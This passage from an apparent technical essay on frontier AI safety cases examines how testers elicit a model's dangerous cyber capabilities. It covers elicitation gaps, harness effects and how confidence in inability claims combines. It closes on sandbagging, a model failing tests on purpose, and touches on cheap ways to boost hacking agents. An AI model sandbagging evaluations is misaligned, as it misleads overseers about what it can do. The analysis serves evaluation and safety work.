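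Sloppy conduct is also more dangerous in an equivalence trial, because anything that blurs the difference between the groups makes them look equivalent. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Among the 128 who attended regularly, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Analysing everyone is the standard cautious choice for showing that a treatment works, but a developer arguing for inability should report both results and rely on the one less favourable to its claim.

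Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk. Newer models and tools have appeared since, and more experienced users might have got more help from the same models. For example, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse.

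## How fully testing draws out what a model can do

Running the same test more times reduces sampling error, but it still shows only how the model performs with the testers' own prompts, tools and limits. Someone else may get better performance from the model. The difference is the elicitation gap, s2 − s1 in the earlier equation. The cyber template covers this gap with side-claim C7.x, that the testers drew out the model's capabilities as fully as the risk model requires.

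### What testers can change

Testers have five main ways of getting more out of a finished model. Only the last one alters the model itself.

| Method | What it changes | A failure it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions and background the model receives | The model does half the job and suggests that a person finish it |
| Tools | The actions the model can take | The model does long sums without a calculator because it can't run code |
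| Scaffolding | What the model remembers, and how it plans and checks its work | The model loses track of what it found out earlier |
| More attempts and compute | How long a run may last, and how many runs there are | The run stops while the model is still making progress |
| Fine-tuning | The model's internal parameters | The model refuses, or handles its tools badly, whatever the prompt |

Any of these changes can also make a model worse. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, fine-tuned a model on 33 of its own successful runs. Five passes over this data improved its results on new tasks, but ten passes made its attempts more alike, so repeating them helped less. Testers can always go back to an earlier set-up, though, so the best true average among the set-ups they have tried never falls. Elicitation can therefore only raise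 the known lower bound on a capability.

The best measured score tends to overstate how good the set-up behind it is. Suppose testers try 20 set-ups once each on 40 tasks, and all 20 have a true average of 30%. The best of them will typically score about 43% by chance. Reporting 43% is the cautious choice in an inability argument, but the testers may then spend weeks developing a set-up that was only lucky. To find out how good it is, they need fresh runs, preferably on tasks they haven't used for development.

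### Measured gains

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers working at or with AISI, measured how much models gain from more compute and more attempts. The main experiment ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, with the same simple scaffold throughout. Each model had ten runs at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the testers told it whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

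| Benchmark | Larger token budget | Repeated answers within a run | Same budget split into ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | +11.7 (1 to 10 million) | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +14.2 | +28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16 to 30 million) | +14.4 | +2.8 |
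| TerminalBench (command-line work) | +1.3 (7.3 to 10 million) | +10.4 | +6.3 |

The columns overlap, so their figures can't simply be added. The last two count a task as solved if any answer or any run succeeded, which overstates the benefit to a user who can't tell good answers from bad ones. The FrontierMath figures rest on only 12 tasks and vary widely between models. Still, repeated answers help on all five benchmarks, while the other two methods help a lot on some and far less on others. Testers can't know beforehand how much they would lose by skipping a method.

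Models perform much better on cyber tasks when given larger token budgets. On UK AISI's suite of 71 capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of the tasks only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14.

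AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the ones most like a real attack. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones did. A developer who measured the elicitation gap on last year's model and reuses that figure as this year's allowance will probably set the allowance too low. Newer models gain less than older ones from splitting the budget into separate runs, and on FrontierMath splitting it lowered the scores of three of the newest models.

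Wei and colleagues compared five ways an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside help: more attempts, longer runs, rewriting the prompt after each failure, fine-tuning on the agent's own successes, and letting the model redesign its scaffold. The best method raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting rate, using about eight hours on one graphics processor and costing under $36. Part of this gain comes from retries, since the starting rate was for a single attempt. They tested only one mid-sized open model, on tasks from a competition for high-school students, so the size of the gain may not carry over to stronger models or harder targets. Rewriting the prompt after a failure worked better than trying again with the same prompt, so a limit calculated from repeated runs with a fixed prompt, like those in the last section, is too low for a user who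 learns from failed attempts.

### One model, two harnesses

The widest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports results for the same model in two harnesses (scaffolding). In the Standard harness, the model has to write anything it will need later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

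| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had already found the likely cause. In July, its staff were puzzled by the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). They noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

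The comparison shows that 62.7% was not Astra's ceiling. If 80% had been a danger threshold, a developer relying on the Standard harness would have reported a 17-point margin and made a false inability claim. Chance can't explain the gap, because the worst Provider Adapter result is 34 points above the best Standard one. A limit on the user's budget wouldn't have excluded the better method either, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the features are also documented and open to any developer who uses OpenAI's interface. An inability claim about such users has to cover those features.

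The 37-point gap can't be assumed for every test. It arose because OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and the Standard harness discarded it, so testers whose scaffold already preserves reasoning would gain nothing from this change. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but that 92-point difference doesn't show how much better Astra is, because Sol's figure comes from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize reasonably uses that harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions. An inability argument, however, depends on the best result that any permitted use could get, and a harness designed for fair comparison may be a poor guide to that.

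OpenAI investigated because the low score on a prominent benchmark looked wrong and reflected badly on its model. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is commercially good for developers, so they have much less reason to read the logs and look for a faulty setting. One simple check is whether a developer's danger tests used at least the harness and settings behind its products and advertised scores.

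### What the template offers as evidence

The template splits C7.x into two claims. C8.1 rules out "prosaic underelicitation", which means the testers used too little effort or skill. C8.2 rules out sandbagging, which a later section covers. Side-claim C8.x, that these are the only important sources of underelicitation, is an assumption.

Under the most demanding standard Goemans and colleagues describe for C8.1, testers give the model tools and scaffolding and fine-tune it on relevant data. They refine this setup over several rounds on a development set, a group of tasks kept for practice, until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they stop only when they know of no approach that would predictably bring a large improvement. They then document the process and give the report and run transcripts to an independent reviewer.

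Three items of evidence support this, and they differ in strength. The first, E8.1, is that the testers followed outside guidelines and passed governance audits, such as one against ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation. This shows only that they followed a process, which is not enough for a safety case. For example, an auditor could approve every procedure at a company even if its test harness deleted the model's reasoning after each step.

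Evidence E8.2 is that the testers watch leaderboards and software repositories to keep up with the best public techniques. Defeater D8.1 is that some people have reason to keep their improvements private, and those won't appear on a leaderboard.

E8.3, supervised fine-tuning, is the strongest of the three because it tests the model directly, but the result depends on the demonstrations. Defeater D8.2 is that a nation state may have better demonstrations. Goemans and colleagues add that demonstrations can be unsuitable for the model, which may be unable to learn the experts' method but able to succeed with one the testers never considered. Fine-tuning also doesn't fix a bad harness. If the harness loses the model's notes halfway through a long task, it will keep losing them however well the testers have trained the model.

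The template's remedy for both defeaters is the conservative threshold, but the measurements above show that it is hard to decide how large the margin should be. The earlier worked example allowed 10 points for the elicitation gap. That would have more than covered the gain from a larger token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, fallen slightly short on FrontierMath, and covered less than a third of what Astra gained from a change of harness.

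### Elicitation protocols

The template cites METR's (2024) guidelines as an example for E8.1. Testers improve their set-up on development tasks and then measure the result on a separate test suite, because a scaffold can become fitted to the development tasks, for instance through a hint that helps with only one of them. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a warning sign, and recommends then trying a less tuned set-up, which may do better on new tasks.

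The guidelines sort failures into three types:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. Examples are refusals, crashes and a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks makes mistakes.

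Testers must remove spurious failures even from the final test, by fixing the fault and rerunning the task, helping the model past it, or counting the run as a success. They try to fix real failures on the development set, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. Suppose a model solves 6 of 40 test tasks and 10 of its 34 failures were spurious. Its score is 15% if the testers ignore the guidelines and leave the spurious failures in, and 40% if they count all ten as successes. Rerunning those ten tasks properly would give a score between the two.

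Sorting real failures from spurious ones requires judgement, and people can disagree. ARC Prize had analysed the shortcomings of an earlier OpenAI model on ARC-AGI-3. When OpenAI's staff read Sol's attempts, they too thought at first that the model "didn't appear too bright", which would be a real failure. After looking further, they blamed the harness, which makes the failure spurious. METR asks for a third party to check that every failed run has an explanation and that the explanation fits the rules, but a reviewer who saw only the transcripts could easily have accepted the first diagnosis.

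Transcript review does find more ordinary faults. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a systematic review of 6,390 runs that found refusals and faulty tool use. But a review can't uncover a method that nobody tried, and AISI notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether somebody could engineer the model to solve more tasks.

METR also wants testers to run the whole procedure on a model whose abilities they already know, to check that the score comes out as expected. Its rules are stricter about discarding successes than failures, since a developer could otherwise lower the score by declaring successes invalid. The testers also sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR suggests checking the declaration later by having another team try to beat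 the score and by comparing the projection with what users achieve.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them. More guidance exists now, but there is no single agreed standard. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, does not cover scaffolding design and refers readers to several other documents, including an example protocol by METR.

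*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises UK AISI's own checklist, which is closer to a guide to good experiments. Researchers start from a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and decide what kind of analysis they will do. They check that no test answers have leaked into the material they use for development, fix obvious failures, and try the available prompting techniques. They also report the techniques that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them and reviewers can see how wide the search was. AISI calls elicitation part science and part craft, and treats the more creative parts of its checklist as evolving norms. A developer can follow every item and still miss a technique that would have drawn out the capability.

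Readers need to know at least how the testers elicited a model's capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without this information, a claim about those capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, such a claim is measured but not yet useful.

### When testers may stop

Testers cannot try everything, so each protocol has a stopping rule. METR lets testers stop once they have dealt with all spurious failures and all other major types of failure, or only the five most important of those other types if new ones keep appearing. In the second case some problems may remain unsolved, which METR accepts because its procedure is meant to measure what moderate effort would achieve, with a margin for what more effort could add.

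The template's stricter-sounding rule, to stop when returns diminish, still depends on which methods the testers use. Suppose someone had tested Astra in the Standard harness and kept raising the reasoning effort. The step from medium to high adds 16 points, the next adds 4.5 and the last adds 3.4. Returns are clearly diminishing, so under the rule the tester would stop at about 63%. The 99.9% score came from a kind of change that the tester had not tried.

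HealthBench shows the same thing within a single study. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and budgets hundreds of times larger added 0.3 points. But splitting the budget across ten separate runs raised the share of tasks with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. So McFadyen and colleagues describe flat curves as properties of their protocol, not limits of the models.

A plateau shows that the maximum of s(u) has stopped rising over one family of methods, A. It puts no limit on the maximum over another family, B, or over combinations of the two. To get from the plateau to a limit on capability, the developer needs a further side-claim that no permitted method outside A, alone or combined with methods in A, would raise the score by more than the stated allowance. That side-claim is most of what C8.1 was meant to establish.

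The scale on which testers plot their results can also mislead them. Suppose a model scores 10% with 1 million tokens and gains another 10 points with each tenfold increase. Going from 9 to 10 million tokens adds less than half a point, which looks like a plateau on a linear scale, but an attacker who uses 100 million tokens gets 30%. McFadyen and colleagues avoid this mistake by measuring the gain per tenfold increase and treating anything under one point as a plateau. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) considers a single raw score adequate only when a larger budget hardly changes it. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model reaches no new tasks. With such a budget, testers would know when to stop adding tokens, but not when to stop trying other scaffolds.

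An outside team helps more than another round by the same people, because outsiders may try different kinds of methods. If the developer measured 12%, the allowance of 10 points looks reasonable if the outsiders reach 15%, but far too small if they reach 30%. Outsiders' failure to improve the score is weaker evidence if they used the same public agent as the developer or don't know how the company trained the model. Independent testers can also get less out of a model than its makers do, as the harness built by ARC Prize shows, so a comparison is most useful when each team sees what the other tried.

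METR's guidelines acknowledge in a footnote that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings large gains within a week. METR doesn't require testers to rule this out, only to warrant that no *known* approach would predictably have that effect. The template's ideal standard is also a claim about what the testers know, like "we found no evidence that the model can do X". C2.1 is about every realistic use, so the safety margin has to cover the difference.

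### Matching the effort to the threat actor

C7.x requires only as much elicitation as the risk model calls for. Goemans and colleagues think that limited effort may be enough when the threat actor is unsophisticated. AISI distinguishes actors by their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A developer who later adds a more capable actor to the case therefore has to argue C7.x again from the beginning.

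The risk model also determines which kinds of help testers should give. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points when testers told the model whether each one was right, and 9 points when they didn't. Someone attacking a program on their own computer gets that feedback by seeing whether each attempt works. If the target is a live network that allows only one attempt, testers can leave out retries but not the attacker's preparation. As Wei and colleagues point out, this might include practising on a copy of the system and fine-tuning the model on the results.

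Developers' written policies are often vague on this point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether they elicit a model's capabilities as thoroughly as the threat actors they are worried about could. It gives one framework 75% on this criterion for tying the testers' resources to those of the threat actors, but notes that the framework doesn't say what resources it assumes the actors have. Without knowing those assumptions, an outsider can't judge whether the testers' resources matched.

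Developers can also underestimate unsophisticated actors by forgetting that these actors can use other people's work, like the free agent in the earlier example. The gains that Wei and colleagues measured cost only a small fraction of the data analyst's $1,000 budget. To account for this, C8.1 might be revised to read: "No method available to a data analyst with $1,000 and four weeks, including free software, would raise the model's average on either suite by more than 10 points." Testers could try to refute this claim by giving several skilled people the same money and time to raise the model's scores. If these people, who know more than a data analyst, gain only 4 points, the developer has some support for its 10-point allowance.

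## Elicitation adequacy as an assumption, a side-claim or an evidenced subclaim

Every inability argument needs some version of the condition that the testers came close enough to the model's best performance. The revised C8.1, about the data analyst, is one example. A developer can put this condition in several places in a Claims-Arguments-Evidence diagram. The placement makes little logical difference, but it affects who has to defend the condition and how much confidence the whole case seems to deserve.

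### Four ways to write the condition

Take the claim "A data analyst with $1,000 and four weeks cannot get the model to average 30% on the vulnerability-finding suite". The testers' best method averaged 12%, and to keep things simple, suppose there is no sampling error. The claim is then true exactly if the elicitation gap is less than 18 points. The developer has four ways to write this condition:

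- **Assumption.** The claim rests on the score of 12% and on a node that reads "The testers drew out the model's abilities adequately". There is nothing under that node.
- **Side-claim.** A substitution step leads from "The model averaged 12% in our tests" up to the claim. The statement "No method open to the analyst would add as much as 18 points" hangs off the side of the step, with or without evidence of its own.
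- **Subclaim.** The claim rests on two subclaims of equal rank: "The model averaged 12% in our tests" and "No method open to the analyst would add as much as 18 points". Under the latter are the results of outside teams, fine-tuning runs and transcripts.
- **Margin.** The claim itself changes to "The model would stay below 30% even if its score rose by 10 points". The score report is enough to support this, since 12 + 10 = 22.

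The margin version still needs the condition, but moves it to a claim higher up. "Even if its score rose by 10 points" leaves open whether the score could rise by 20, so to conclude that the analyst cannot reach 30%, the developer must also claim that the gap is no more than 10 points. The margin does give reviewers a number to dispute. A reviewer who thinks that better scaffolding could add 25 points can see that the case fails, which they couldn't tell from the word "adequately".

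Of the four names, "side-claim" and "subclaim" describe a node's position, "assumption" means that nobody has supported the node, and "margin" describes its content. A single node can therefore be both a side-claim and an assumption.

### How published arguments handle it

Clymer and colleagues use the subclaim form. One of their six premises is that fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant abilities, and another is that the system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning. Someone can therefore accept the test results and still reject the argument because they doubt the first premise. Clymer and colleagues say it could be false because the demonstrations might be unsuitable, too few or too similar, the training might fail to find a good solution, or an advanced system might resist the training. They concede that researchers don't yet understand the assumptions behind the method well. Stating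 the premise explicitly doesn't give the developer evidence for it.

The cyber template combines all four forms. C7.x is a side-claim, C8.1 on insufficient effort and C8.2 on sandbagging are subclaims with evidence, and the conservative thresholds provide a margin. C8.x, the claim that there are no other important sources of underelicitation, is an assumption.

C8.x is doubtful on the template's own definitions. Prosaic underelicitation covers only effort that falls short of what the threat actor could foreseeably manage. Suppose the testers do everything anyone could have foreseen and the model does its best, but a hobbyist later finds an odd way of wording the tasks that doubles the score. C8.1 and C8.2 would both be true, yet the testers would have measured only half the score the model could reach. Fine-tuning can also fail for purely technical reasons. Goemans and colleagues discuss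 this under sandbagging, although a model whose training did not converge isn't deliberately underperforming.

A developer could make C8.x true by definition by calling every shortfall "prosaic" unless the model causes it deliberately. C8.1 would then have to cover the hobbyist's discovery too, and neither leaderboards nor audits can show that no such discovery remains to be made. The developer could instead exclude the discovery from the inability claim, because the template's definition of a realistic setting includes only "practical and typical" enhancements, and a trick known to one hobbyist isn't typical. But if the hobbyist publishes the trick and thousands of people copy it, it becomes typical, and the inability claim is false even though the testers met all the template's requirements.

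### Turning an assumption into a subclaim

The split between subclaims and side-claims is only a matter of method, so moving a condition from one to the other does not change whether it is true. Finding evidence for the condition, however, can greatly change confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with software testing, which relies on a test oracle to decide whether a program's output is correct. A bad oracle can let a faulty program pass. In the first version of their argument, they assume that the oracle is correct, with 92% confidence.

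They then use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to model how the parts depend on one another. With their invented figures, a faulty program passes the tests about 33% of the time. The oracle strongly affects the outcome, but nobody has checked it. If the developer tests only against specifications that reviewers rate as easy to test, the chance of a faulty program passing falls to about 13%. In the revised argument, the correctness of the oracle is a subclaim supported by this rating and by reviews of the oracle, and confidence in that subclaim rises to 98%.

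Elicitation determines what a failure on a capability test means, because a dangerous model can fail the suite if elicitation is poor, just as a faulty program can pass with a bad oracle. The example shows that a summary figure can hide the problem. Confidence in the top claim, calculated as an average over the subclaims, rises only from 96% to 98%, while the chance of accepting a faulty program falls by more than half. A developer who looked only at the 96% would have little reason to check the oracle.

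### For and against leaving it as an assumption

The best argument for treating elicitation adequacy as an assumption is that nobody can test a technique that nobody has invented. A developer who writes "no unknown technique would help" as a subclaim has to leave it without evidence or cite documents that have little to do with it, such as an audit certificate. Marking the node as an assumption is more honest. Bloomfield and Rushby accept assumptions at the bottom of a finished case, provided assessors or subject experts record how likely each one is to be true. They add that an estimate based on historical experience, data and analysis should perhaps become an argument of its own.

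This last point weakens the argument for treating elicitation adequacy as an assumption, because a developer may be unable to name the next technique but still have evidence about how much it is likely to add. Similarly, an insurer can't say which houses will burn down next year but knows roughly how many will. Records of how far earlier models improved after their tests are evidence of this kind, though a new model may differ from earlier ones.

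Another objection to treating elicitation adequacy as an assumption is that nobody has to defend it. A reviewer will ask for evidence if a subclaim has none, but an assumption looks complete without any. The testers know most about its weaknesses, and may remember running out of time before trying a second scaffold, but their employer usually wants to release the model. If nobody gives the assumption a probability, any calculation of confidence in the case will treat it as certain.

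Assuming adequacy is also hard to justify when the case already contains reasons to doubt it, as the template does in defeaters D8.1 and D8.2. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly criticises a published case for listing important defeaters without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. The reviewers conclude that nobody can accept a case's residual risks while it has unmitigated defeaters.

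A developer could allow assumptions but hold them to a standard. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, want developers to search their safety cases for idealisations and simplifications and show that each is "true enough" for the decision. They call these "felicitous falsehoods", drawing on the philosopher Catherine Elgin. "The testers drew out everything the model can do" is a good candidate for this check, since it is almost certainly false of every model tested so far. If the model scored 1% against a threshold of 30%, the falsehood probably doesn't matter. If it scored 25%, a modest improvement in prompting could change the decision, so the statement isn't true enough.

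A developer that keeps the assumption can at least make someone responsible for it. The form proposed in *Defeater Cards* has fields for the node that a doubt affects, the reviewers and their expertise, the event that would trigger the doubt, how the developer monitors it and what risk remains. For C8.x, the trigger might be "someone outside the company raises the score on either suite by more than 10 points", and the person responsible would then have to reopen the case.

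### Rules for combining confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby used to offer two general rules, one that multiplies the confidence in all the subclaims and one that adds up the doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. Their December 2025 rules depend instead on how the subclaims support the parent claim. To show how much the position of the condition matters, the table applies them to three subclaims with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

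| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: each removes doubts by a different route, and they fail independently | Multiply the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | 99.7% |
| Contained: the weaker ones add nothing to the strongest | Take the highest | 90% |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate part of the problem | Average them, weighted by each part's share of the concern | 85% with equal weights |
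| Cumulative: each builds on the one before, and the claim needs them all | Multiply, taking each figure on condition that the earlier subclaims are true | 76.1%, if the conditional figures for the last two are 89% and 95% |
| Unknown, and the claim needs them all | Add the doubts and subtract the result from 1 | 55% |

Whatever the relation, the next step is to multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim. An example that Bloomfield and Rushby take from a critique by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway shows why. In another team's method, a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, with the side condition that the list is complete. Cutting confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%, even though the list was then almost certainly incomplete. Multiplying by confidence in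 the side-claim gives 89.9% in the first case and practically zero in the second, which Bloomfield and Rushby would reject as unsound before calculating anything. C8.x, the claim that a list of possible failures is complete, is a side-claim of this type.

For side-claims other than elicitation adequacy, multiplying can give too low a figure. In one of their examples, software testing gives 95% confidence in a claim and a separate automated analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are diverse, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Confidence that they are diverse is 90%, so multiplying gives 89.5%, less than testing gave by itself. Yet even if the two methods overlapped completely, the developer would still have the 95% from testing. Elicitation has no such fallback, because if the testers missed what the model can do, the test results no longer support the claim at all.

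### Three tests and one elicitation team

Suppose a developer runs three kinds of test on the same model: an automated suite, a human uplift study and a trial in which security professionals work with the model. Each alone would give 90% confidence that the model can't help the data analyst, provided that the elicitation was adequate. If the tests are diverse, the doubts multiply:

1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 99.9%.

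Suppose all three share one side-claim, "The testers drew out the model's abilities adequately", held with 70% confidence. The overall confidence is then 0.999 × 0.7, or about 70%. Without the side-claim, or with an assumption that nobody has rated, the case would appear 99.9% certain.

If the elicitation for each test had its own 70% chance of being adequate, independently of the others, the condition would belong inside each test's part of the argument. Each test would then give 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% confidence and leave 37% doubt, and the three together would give

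1 − 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 95%.

| Number of tests | One shared elicitation condition | A separate, independent condition for each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 86.3% |
| 3 | 69.9% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 70.0% | 99.3% |

With a shared condition, more tests cannot raise confidence above 70%. A developer could therefore make its case look much stronger by drawing the condition three times instead of once, without doing further work.

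Drawing elicitation adequacy three times is rarely justified if one team does all the elicitation. The team will probably use the same harness, prompts and ideas about what the model is good at, under the same deadline. If the harness discards the model's reasoning after each step, as in the ARC-AGI-3 case, the model will do worse in every test that uses that harness. Barrett and colleagues make the same point about another part of the cyber template, where a shared budget, team and set of research insights can link claims that look separate. The human uplift study may be a partial exception, since its participants choose their own prompts, but they usually use the model through an interface that the same company set up.

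The right figure will often lie between the two columns. Suppose there is a 50% chance that one common factor decides whether the elicitation is adequate in all three tests, and a 50% chance that adequacy varies independently from test to test. Overall confidence is then halfway between 69.9% and 94.9%, or about 82%. Nobody can measure that 50% directly, but a developer can try several values and see whether the decision changes. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such "what if" exercises when assessors don't know how far their subclaims are correlated.

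The developer should therefore spend its next month on a second elicitation team rather than a fourth test. Only the highest score matters, so the elicitation is adequate if either team comes close enough to the model's best performance. If each team has a 70% chance of doing so and they fail independently, the chance that elicitation is inadequate falls from 30% to 9%, and confidence in the whole case rises from about 70% to about 91%. This only works if the second team is properly separate from the first.

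### Position and rule

A developer who writes the condition as a subclaim can also apply the wrong rule from the table. Suppose confidence in the measured score is 98% and confidence in the elicitation is 70%. The claim needs both, so the subclaims are cumulative and the result is 0.98 × 0.7, or about 69%, the same as with a side-claim. The developer would wrongly get 84% by averaging them as parts of a partition, or 99.4% by treating them as diverse.

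The higher figures can't be right, because two statements together are never more likely to be true than the less likely one, here 70%. Averaging makes sense for a partition because each figure there measures how much of the concern about one part the evidence has removed. It's easy to average C8.1 and C8.2 by mistake, since a split by cause of failure looks like a partition. If 75% is the probability that the testers made enough effort, C7.x can't have more than 75% confidence, however sure the developer is that the model wasn't sandbagging. Making the condition a side-claim avoids the mistake, because confidence in a side-claim is always multiplied.

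None of these figures is the probability that the model is harmless, so 70% confidence doesn't mean a 30% chance of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a formula that separates the two questions:

risk = (chance that the argument is right) × (risk if it is right) + (chance that it is wrong) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose the chance that the model can help the analyst is 1% if the argument is right and 20% if it is wrong. With 70% confidence in the argument, the overall chance is 0.7% + 6%, or 6.7%. Six of those 6.7 percentage points come from the possibility that the argument is wrong, and the test results give no basis for estimating the 20%.

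Strictly, a case with a side-claim at 70% shouldn't reach this stage, because the logic has to be in order first. A reviewer who gives adequacy only 70% probably has a specific doubt. The calculation is still useful before then, because it shows which doubt matters most.

### Why each part may need 99.3%

The fragment in which Barrett and colleagues needed such high confidence supports the claim that the developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim has three subclaims: monitoring detects every such attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the system goes offline within a day of the top-level claim becoming false. Each subclaim has a body of evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, and another side-claim covers the step that joins the subclaims. The seven-day claim depends on all seven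 of these parts.

With invented figures between 60% and 90% for the parts, multiplying gives about 17% confidence, and adding the doubts gives a negative number, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. They then asked how confident a developer would have to be in each part, if all were equal, to reach 95% overall. If p is that figure, the two rules give

p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 99.27%, and

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p = 99.29%.

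Since the fragment is only a small piece of the template, they expect a whole case to need even more. They also point out that both rules penalise thoroughness, because splitting one vague claim into three precise ones adds places for doubt and can give the more careful case a lower score.

Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example when they published their new rules. Each subclaim builds on the one before, since staff can only respond to an attack that someone has detected. They therefore class the fragment as cumulative and conclude that multiplying is exact, as long as each figure is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. This gives 21.8% for the three subclaims, and including the side-claim on the joining step, at 80%, brings it back to 17%. They answer the objection that the subclaims aren't independent by saying that the conditional figures already allow for this. The new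 rules give higher confidence where subclaims support a claim by different routes, but not where every part of the argument has to hold.

The argument that elicitation was adequate is partly of the latter sort, because C7.x depends on C8.1, C8.2, C8.x and the claim about the score all being true. If a developer is equally confident in all four, it needs 98.7% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. Repeated runs can give a developer that much confidence in the score, and a second team can add support for C8.1, but it is hard to see what could justify 98.7% for C8.x as it stands. Barrett and colleagues suggest that high confidence may be easier to reach if several different lines of argument support one claim, or if the claim itself contains a probability. A margin helps in a similar way to a stated probability, because a developer can be much more confident that the gap is below 18 points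 than that there is no gap.

### Choosing between the four forms

The developer can start from the break-even gap, which is the threshold minus the measured score and the allowance for sampling error. In the data analyst's case it is 18 points, or 10 if sampling error takes up 8. The choice then depends on three questions, in this order:

1. *Would any plausible gap reach the break-even point?* If not, an assumption is good enough, as long as the developer records the break-even gap and the reason for thinking it out of reach. A model that scores 1% against a threshold of 60% might qualify. A model that scores 12% against 30% doesn't, because some of the gains in the previous section were larger than 18 points.
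2. *Can anyone produce evidence about how well the testers elicited this model?* If so, the condition should have that evidence under it. Where one team's elicitation affects several tests, the condition belongs in a single side-claim above the point where the tests join, so that the doubt counts in full. Where it affects only one test, a subclaim in that test's part of the argument does as well, provided that the developer multiplies.
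3. *Is there evidence about the size of the gap for comparable models?* If that is all there is, the developer should write the condition as a margin and cite the data behind the number.

If the answer to both of the last two questions is no and a plausible gap could change the decision, none of the four forms helps. The developer has to describe the claim as unsupported or make a weaker claim that its evidence supports, such as one about an actor with less money.

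C8.x reaches the third question. A hobbyist's trick could change the decision, and no test of this model can rule one out, but records exist of how much unexpected tricks have added to other models. The assumption could therefore become "Sources other than insufficient effort and sandbagging would add no more than 5 points to the score on either suite". The developer would then have to explain where the 5 comes from and subtract it from the 18.

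## Models that underperform on purpose

A model that sandbags fails the test on purpose even though it can do the real task. This breaks R → P, the implication from failure to inability. A second elicitation team may find a prompt or tool that the first team missed, but it may not help with sandbagging, because the model can do badly on purpose for that team too.

Sandbagging can also affect every test at once. Let q be the chance that a capable model would sandbag on the whole set of tests, and m the chance that a capable model trying its best fails one of them. If the tests are otherwise independent, the chance that a capable model fails all n tests is

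q + (1 − q) × mⁿ.

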